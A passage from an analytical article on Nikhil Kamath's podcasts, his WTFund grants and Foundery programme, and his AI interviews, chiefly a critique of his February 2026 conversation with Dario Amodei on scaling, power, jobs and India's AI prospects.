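Kamath does not seem to have replied in public. The show's notes carry a disclaimer that alcohol is injurious to health, that nobody in the video promotes drinking, and that the panellists' views are their own. It is reasonable to explain how a legal industry works, and the format would be of little use if it covered only wholesome ones. But all four guests made their living from alcohol and none was a doctor, so nobody in the discussion was well placed to correct a mistaken claim about health, and a disclaimer does not fix that. In 2025 Kamath bought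 5% of D'yavol Spirits, a drinks company founded by the film star Shah Rukh Khan and his son Aryan.

### WTFund and The Foundery

Kamath has also used the shows to find and support young founders. In the summer of 2023 he ended some episodes by asking viewers to pick a charity. By October he was inviting people under 22 to apply for help with businesses in the industry the panel had discussed. The electric-vehicle episode that December had a form for the fourth edition of a "WTF Fund".

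He launched WTFund as a separate programme in April 2024, for founders aged 25 and under. (UNDP gives April 2023, which is probably a mistake, as the podcast was then a month old.) The fund gives grants and takes no shares in return. If an investor paid Rs 20 lakh for a stake in a start-up worth Rs 2 crore after the investment, the founders would give up 10% of the company, but with a grant of the same size they would keep full ownership.

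Kamath told UNDP that early funding is often impossible to get because most investors want proof that an idea works. "But what about when all you've got is an idea and conviction?" he asked. He also thought many young founders lacked experienced mentors, and Indian education pushed people towards conventional careers.

The third group of winners appeared in a video in January 2026. According to the notes on Podbean, the fund received more than 3,000 applications and chose eight start-ups. One makes a Rs 100 saliva test that screens for oral cancer in under five minutes. Another makes a desktop machine for assembling circuit boards, a third builds rehabilitation robots, and most of the rest sell AI products. At Rs 20 lakh each, the eight grants would total Rs 1.6 crore, a small sum for a billionaire. Some of the winners may gain more from exposure to Kamath's audience than from the money.

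The Foundery, which Kamath started with Kishore Biyani in December 2025, is more intensive. Participants live for 90 days in Alibaug, a coastal town near Mumbai, while they work on consumer brands. Biyani, who founded the Big Bazaar supermarket chain, had been on "WTF is" twice, first to discuss e-commerce and then to explain how to build a fashion, beauty or home brand. Kamath brought up the Foundery in the opening minutes of his interview with Sunak and Murty in March 2026.

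## How the podcasts came to cover AI

AI was among Kamath's first subjects. "WTF is ChatGPT: Heaven or Hell?" came out on 14 May 2023, two months after the metaverse episode, and ran for two and a half hours. Bhat, Bedi and Radhakrishna returned from that first panel, joined by Varun Mayya, a start-up founder described in the episode notes as an AI expert. Mayya seemed to think that people were "sleepwalking into disaster", according to the notes, which are reproduced on Play Podcasts. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and none of the guests worked for a company that built such models.

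The first "People by WTF" interview devoted to AI came in December 2024. These are the main AI episodes up to the end of May 2026:

| Date | Guest | AI subjects in the show's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2023 | Mayya, Bhat, Bedi and Radhakrishna | ChatGPT and its dangers |
| 16 June 2024 | Bill Gates | AI as capable as people, and its effect on jobs |
| 1 December 2024 | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | How AI works and what it lacks |
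| 30 June 2025 | Nikesh Arora, head of the security firm Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity; whether India should build its own model |
| 2 August 2025 | Vinod Khosla, venture investor | Free education and healthcare; whether AI is a bubble |
| 14 August 2025 | Sam Altman | GPT-5, start-ups and the future of capital |
| 1 September 2025 | Three Silicon Valley investors | AI trends, data centres and India |
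| 30 November 2025 | Elon Musk | Work, income and regulation |
| 11 January 2026 | Omar Al Olama, AI minister of the United Arab Emirates | AI and government |
| 13 February 2026 | Yuval Noah Harari | AI and religious authority |
| 24 February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Scaling, safety, jobs and India |
| 2 March 2026 | Chamath Palihapitiya, investor | AI investing and hype |

The change is clearer in the episodes about other subjects. Going by the notes in MyPodcastData, AI came up in four of the first nine "People by WTF" interviews and in all of the next 13, beginning with Ted Sarandos of Netflix in June 2025. Kamath and Sarandos discussed whether AI could make films, and Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber talked about how it might change travel.

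By then almost everyone who ran a large company had views on AI, and it was hard to advise a 25-year-old on what to build without mentioning it. Kamath was also trying the tools himself. In his interview with Amodei, transcribed by Singju Post (2026), he said that he could not code and had hired a developer to teach him for a couple of hours a day, largely from fear of missing out. He had connected Anthropic's Claude to his email, calendar and files, and used it to write simple programs for researching shares.

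### LeCun on what language models lack

Kamath spent much of the LeCun interview on definitions, from reinforcement learning to the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), and attached a reading list. About 20 minutes, starting an hour in, covered what current AI lacked. LeCun was the best-known sceptic of the idea that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn by predicting the next word, which he argued left them with no lasting memory, a poor grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. He preferred an approach called JEPA, in which a system learns by predicting an abstract summary of the missing part of an image or video rather than every pixel.

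These doubts were reasonable in 2024, but they look much weaker now for work done on a computer. Developers have since trained language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, and the models now prove difficult theorems and complete long programming jobs. LeCun has a stronger case about the physical world. Amodei, who has an incentive to promote his models, told Kamath in February 2026 that they had not done a lot there.

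### Scaling, and the model Anthropic held back

Amodei was a biophysicist before he led research at OpenAI, which he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. When Kamath asked him to explain scaling laws in simple terms, he compared them to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are data, computing power and model size. The reaction stops if one ingredient runs short, but it produces intelligence if developers add all of them in proportion. By intelligence he meant measurable abilities, such as translating, writing code or answering questions about a story.

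The chemical reaction analogy fairly describes how the ingredients limit one another, but it leaves out the cost. In the published scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls by roughly a fixed percentage each time developers multiply the computing power by ten. If that percentage is 10, a thousandfold increase still leaves 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the error. A small drop in error can bring a large gain in ability, so the expense may be worthwhile, but each step takes ten times as much computing as the one before. Kamath did not ask how long anyone could keep paying for this, though he later questioned the industry's finances.

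Kamath asked Amodei whether OpenAI had also believed in scaling, since it took the same path. "Well, yeah — we succeeded," Amodei said, meaning that he and his colleagues had persuaded OpenAI's leaders. He left because he was not convinced that the company was serious about handling the consequences.

Amodei's main evidence that Anthropic was serious was its decision in 2022 not to release an early version of Claude. The company had the model before ChatGPT came out but feared starting an arms race, and it released its own only after another company had done so. Amodei thought the delay had gained the world a few months and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Kamath wrote in his notes to the episode that the company "secretly withheld" the model, though Amodei had told him that the decision was public and well documented.

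Holding back the model was a real sacrifice and deserves some credit. But Anthropic was then a young company with little business to lose, and Amodei himself called the situation a one-time thing. In the same conversation, he said that Anthropic now releases a new model every two or three months. Kamath could have asked what Anthropic would have to discover about a new model today to hold it back.

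The "tsunami" in the episode's title came from a question about Amodei's essays. Kamath thought Amodei had gone from optimism in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 to scepticism in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026. Amodei denied this and said each essay had taken him about a year to write. He said the technical work of controlling AI had gone a little better than he expected, and public awareness had gone worse. He thought models were close to human-level intelligence and compared this to a tsunami already visible on the horizon, which people explained away as "a trick of the light".

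### Power and sincerity

Kamath's questions about power were the best in the interview. He told Amodei that he was probably the most relevant person in the world, and asked whether someone who had once planned to be a professor was best equipped for that. Amodei never quite answered. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with so much power gathering in a few companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident", and then described two checks on it. These were government regulation, which he supports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint most of its board. Kamath did not ask who chooses the trustees, whether they could remove Amodei, or whether shareholders could take away their powers, so viewers could not judge how strong a check the trust is.

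Kamath pressed Amodei harder on his sincerity, asking whether his humility was just something the head of a company with shareholders has to project. Amodei told him to judge companies by their actions, and said that warnings about danger were bad marketing and that regulation would hold Anthropic back commercially. Kamath replied that regulation can also protect the leading companies by making it harder for new ones to enter. Amodei cited California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to disclose their safety tests. He said it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and so covers only Anthropic and three or four others. The exemption addresses the worry about small start-ups, but it does less for a company that grows past the threshold and has to compete with firms that helped shape the rules.

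Kamath then gave Amodei some advice. Kamath had heard him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talk at Davos about preventing change from coming too quickly. He said people on social media distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, so they might believe Amodei more if he admitted he was seeking a profit. Amodei disagreed, citing the 2022 model and his company's positions on chip policy, which had angered some of its own suppliers.

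Kamath asked Amodei, "Dario, isn't this a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad?" If rich people truly believed that, he said, they would stop accumulating wealth and nudge their friends to do the same. Amodei said the comparison was wrong because he does not think AI is bad. He compared himself to someone steering a car towards a good place, around trees and potholes, who may occasionally have to slow down. His position is coherent, but Kamath moved on to consciousness before Amodei had said whether Anthropic would slow down alone if its competitors did not, which was the most important part of Kamath's question.

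### Jobs and skills

Bengaluru, where they were talking, grew rich on IT services, and Kamath wanted to know what would happen to the industry's workers. He compared them to steam engine operators, who are necessary at first but become less so as the machines get simpler to run.

Amodei answered with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. In a ten-week software project, coding might take five weeks and working with the client the other five. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half weeks, nearly all of it client work. Amodei expected companies' relationships and their knowledge of how institutions work to become more valuable for the same reason. He also mentioned radiologists, whose numbers have not fallen although AI now reads scans better than they do.

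"I don't know if I buy that fully," Kamath said. He already used AI to help manage some of his relationships, and thought agents might one day handle most of them. Amodei conceded it was possible, "maybe even likely", that AI would in the long run be better than most people at basically everything, including physical work.

In the nearer term, he expected AI to take over coding first and the rest of software engineering later. He argued that people could do well even with a small share of a job left to them, because someone who does 5% of the work while AI does the other 95% becomes 20 times more productive. The arithmetic is right, but employment also depends on how much software customers want. If each programmer produces 20 times as much and customers want only five times as much, a quarter of the programmers can supply it. Kamath did not raise this question, although it is the one his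 audience most needs answered.

Amodei's advice to a 25-year-old was to consider work that centres on people or the physical world, semiconductors, and anything that builds on AI. He thought critical thinking might matter most because there is so much fake content. Kamath asked whether people would become stupider over the next decade. Amodei said they could if companies and users were careless, and that Anthropic's own studies had found that some, but not all, ways of using AI to write code erode coding skill.

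Musk had taken a much longer view three months earlier. Kamath's notes to that interview list about five minutes on the idea that "working will be optional", alongside a universal high income and the next 20 years. The two men agree about where things may end up, but Amodei talked about which job to choose in the meantime. His answer is more useful to a 22-year-old viewer, since 20 years is half a career. Neither interview covers how someone who loses their job in five years would manage for the 15 years after that.

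### India and the application layer

Amodei said that other AI companies come to India for consumers, while Anthropic wants to supply Indian companies with tools. He said Anthropic was starting to work with most or all of the big IT firms, and that its users and revenue in India had doubled since his previous visit in October.

Kamath asked what an aspiring Indian entrepreneur could do, and Amodei recommended the application layer, meaning products built on AI models trained by other companies. Each new model makes some products possible that would not have worked before. Kamath then asked what would stop Anthropic from copying a successful product he had built on Claude in Bengaluru and taking the revenue. He seems to have discussed a similar question with Altman earlier for nearly six minutes, judging by the heading "the Fate of Wrappers" in the notes. A wrapper is a product that adds little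 to the model it is built on.

Amodei agreed that wrappers have no protection, and advised founders to choose fields that need knowledge Anthropic lacks, such as biology or heavily regulated finance. He would not promise that Anthropic would stay out of any market, and admitted that it had become a strong competitor in coding tools. His finance example was weak, because he had told Kamath earlier in the conversation that Anthropic already offers a version of Claude for financial services. Kamath, who co-founded a stockbroker and an asset manager, did not question the example.

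Kamath also asked whether start-ups should use open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to keep more of their revenue. Amodei said that many of these models do better on public tests than in real use, and that customers want the best model and care little about price. Anthropic sells expensive models, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing this. Investors appear to think his strategy has worked. Kamath put Anthropic's value at $380 billion to $400 billion during the interview, and by November it was $1.5 trillion, according to Business Today's *'Bad example'* (2026).

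### Kamath's own views

Kamath had asked Arora whether AI bets were overblown and whether India should build its own model. Kamath answered both questions himself at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi on 22 October 2026.

His warning to start-ups to raise money quickly was based on the gap between AI investment and revenue. EconoTimes' *Kamath Warns AI Industry May Struggle to Attract Comparable New Capital* (2026) reports that his revenue figure of $100 billion to $200 billion covered only business use, not consumer subscriptions or advertising. He put the annual gap at $700 billion to $800 billion, which implies investment of about $900 billion, so "nearly $1 trillion" was rounded up slightly.

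Comparing one year's investment with the same year's revenue makes the problem look worse than it is, because data centres and chips last for several years. If the equipment lasts five years, the industry has to earn back $200 billion a year on $1 trillion of spending, before running costs and profit. But if investors spend another $1 trillion every year, by the fifth year the industry has to earn back $1 trillion annually. Kamath doubted that investors in the Middle East and elsewhere could keep finding that much new money every year, especially if interest rates on US government debt rose to 5%, 6% or 7%.

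He also estimated that productivity gains could reach $6 trillion to $7 trillion if AI disrupted 10% of the world's services. He assumed a world economy of $100 trillion to $120 trillion, with services making up half to 60%. A tenth of those services is worth $5 trillion to $7.2 trillion, so his arithmetic is about right, but he counted their full value as a gain. If AI did the same work for half the price, the saving would be half as large. Kamath said he had yet to see such gains in practice.

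His concern about funding is reasonable, but his advice on timing deserves some caution, because the Indian market he called a bubble in September 2021 later rose to new highs.

Kamath said of India's chances in frontier AI (the most capable models and the companies that build them), "I think the odds are low." EconoTimes' *Kamath Says India Needs Risk Capital to Compete in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he blamed a lack of risk capital, money that investors can afford to lose. Investment figures support his view. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts US investment at about 50 times India's, though its figures are probably totals over many years. Rich Indian families are investing more, but Business Today's *Indian billionaire family offices ramp up AI bets as funding rises 50%* (2026) puts their AI investments this year at only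 about $760 million, less than a thousandth of Kamath's worldwide figure.

Kamath had told Amodei in February that American investors take more risks partly because their stock market is so large that they can expect to sell their shares eventually, and that India should therefore let its own market flourish. He admitted that this might sound self-serving. This explanation is also incomplete, because new companies already list in India almost daily and the money for frontier AI has still not appeared.

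At the summit he suggested that Indian states should compete for investment as Chinese cities and provinces do, with chief ministers acting more like company executives. For this to work, states would have to keep more of the financial gains from the businesses they attract. He also estimated that adding a megawatt of capacity costs 30% to 40% less in India than in the West.

His careers advice follows from his doubts about funding. A young Indian who cannot raise billions to train a model can still build on someone else's. "I would build on the application layer," he told 17-year-olds later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Nikhil Kamath advises 17-year-olds to build on emerging AI technologies* (2026). Amodei had said the same in February, and Kamath's objection about copying still applies. That objection may matter less to 17-year-olds, who have little to lose if a product fails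 and can learn a lot from building it.

On safety and regulation, Kamath mainly asked questions in the Amodei interview. He raised the risk that rules would protect the leading companies, but did not say whether he wanted governments to regulate AI or how dangerous he thought AI was. His firmest opinion was that AI companies lose public trust when they talk about safety.

### Kamath's interest in data centres

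Kamath told Amodei that he had no "bone in this competition", and did not mention owning shares in Anthropic. Later in the interview, however, he said that "we are investing in a data center business which is Indian in nature", and asked whether countries would control their own data. Amodei expected demand for data centres around the world, and said laws on personal data were one reason to build them locally.

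Kamath disclosed the investment but did not name the company. He had already discussed building data centres in India with LeCun in December 2024, and the notes to the investors' panel of September 2025 include the heading "Data centers: the best bet?" Five months after that panel, he was investing in one. His megawatt estimate in October 2026 was also an argument for building data centres in India, and EconoTimes' report of the speech does not mention his stake. He may well be right about the costs, but listeners weighing the estimate should know that he stands to gain.
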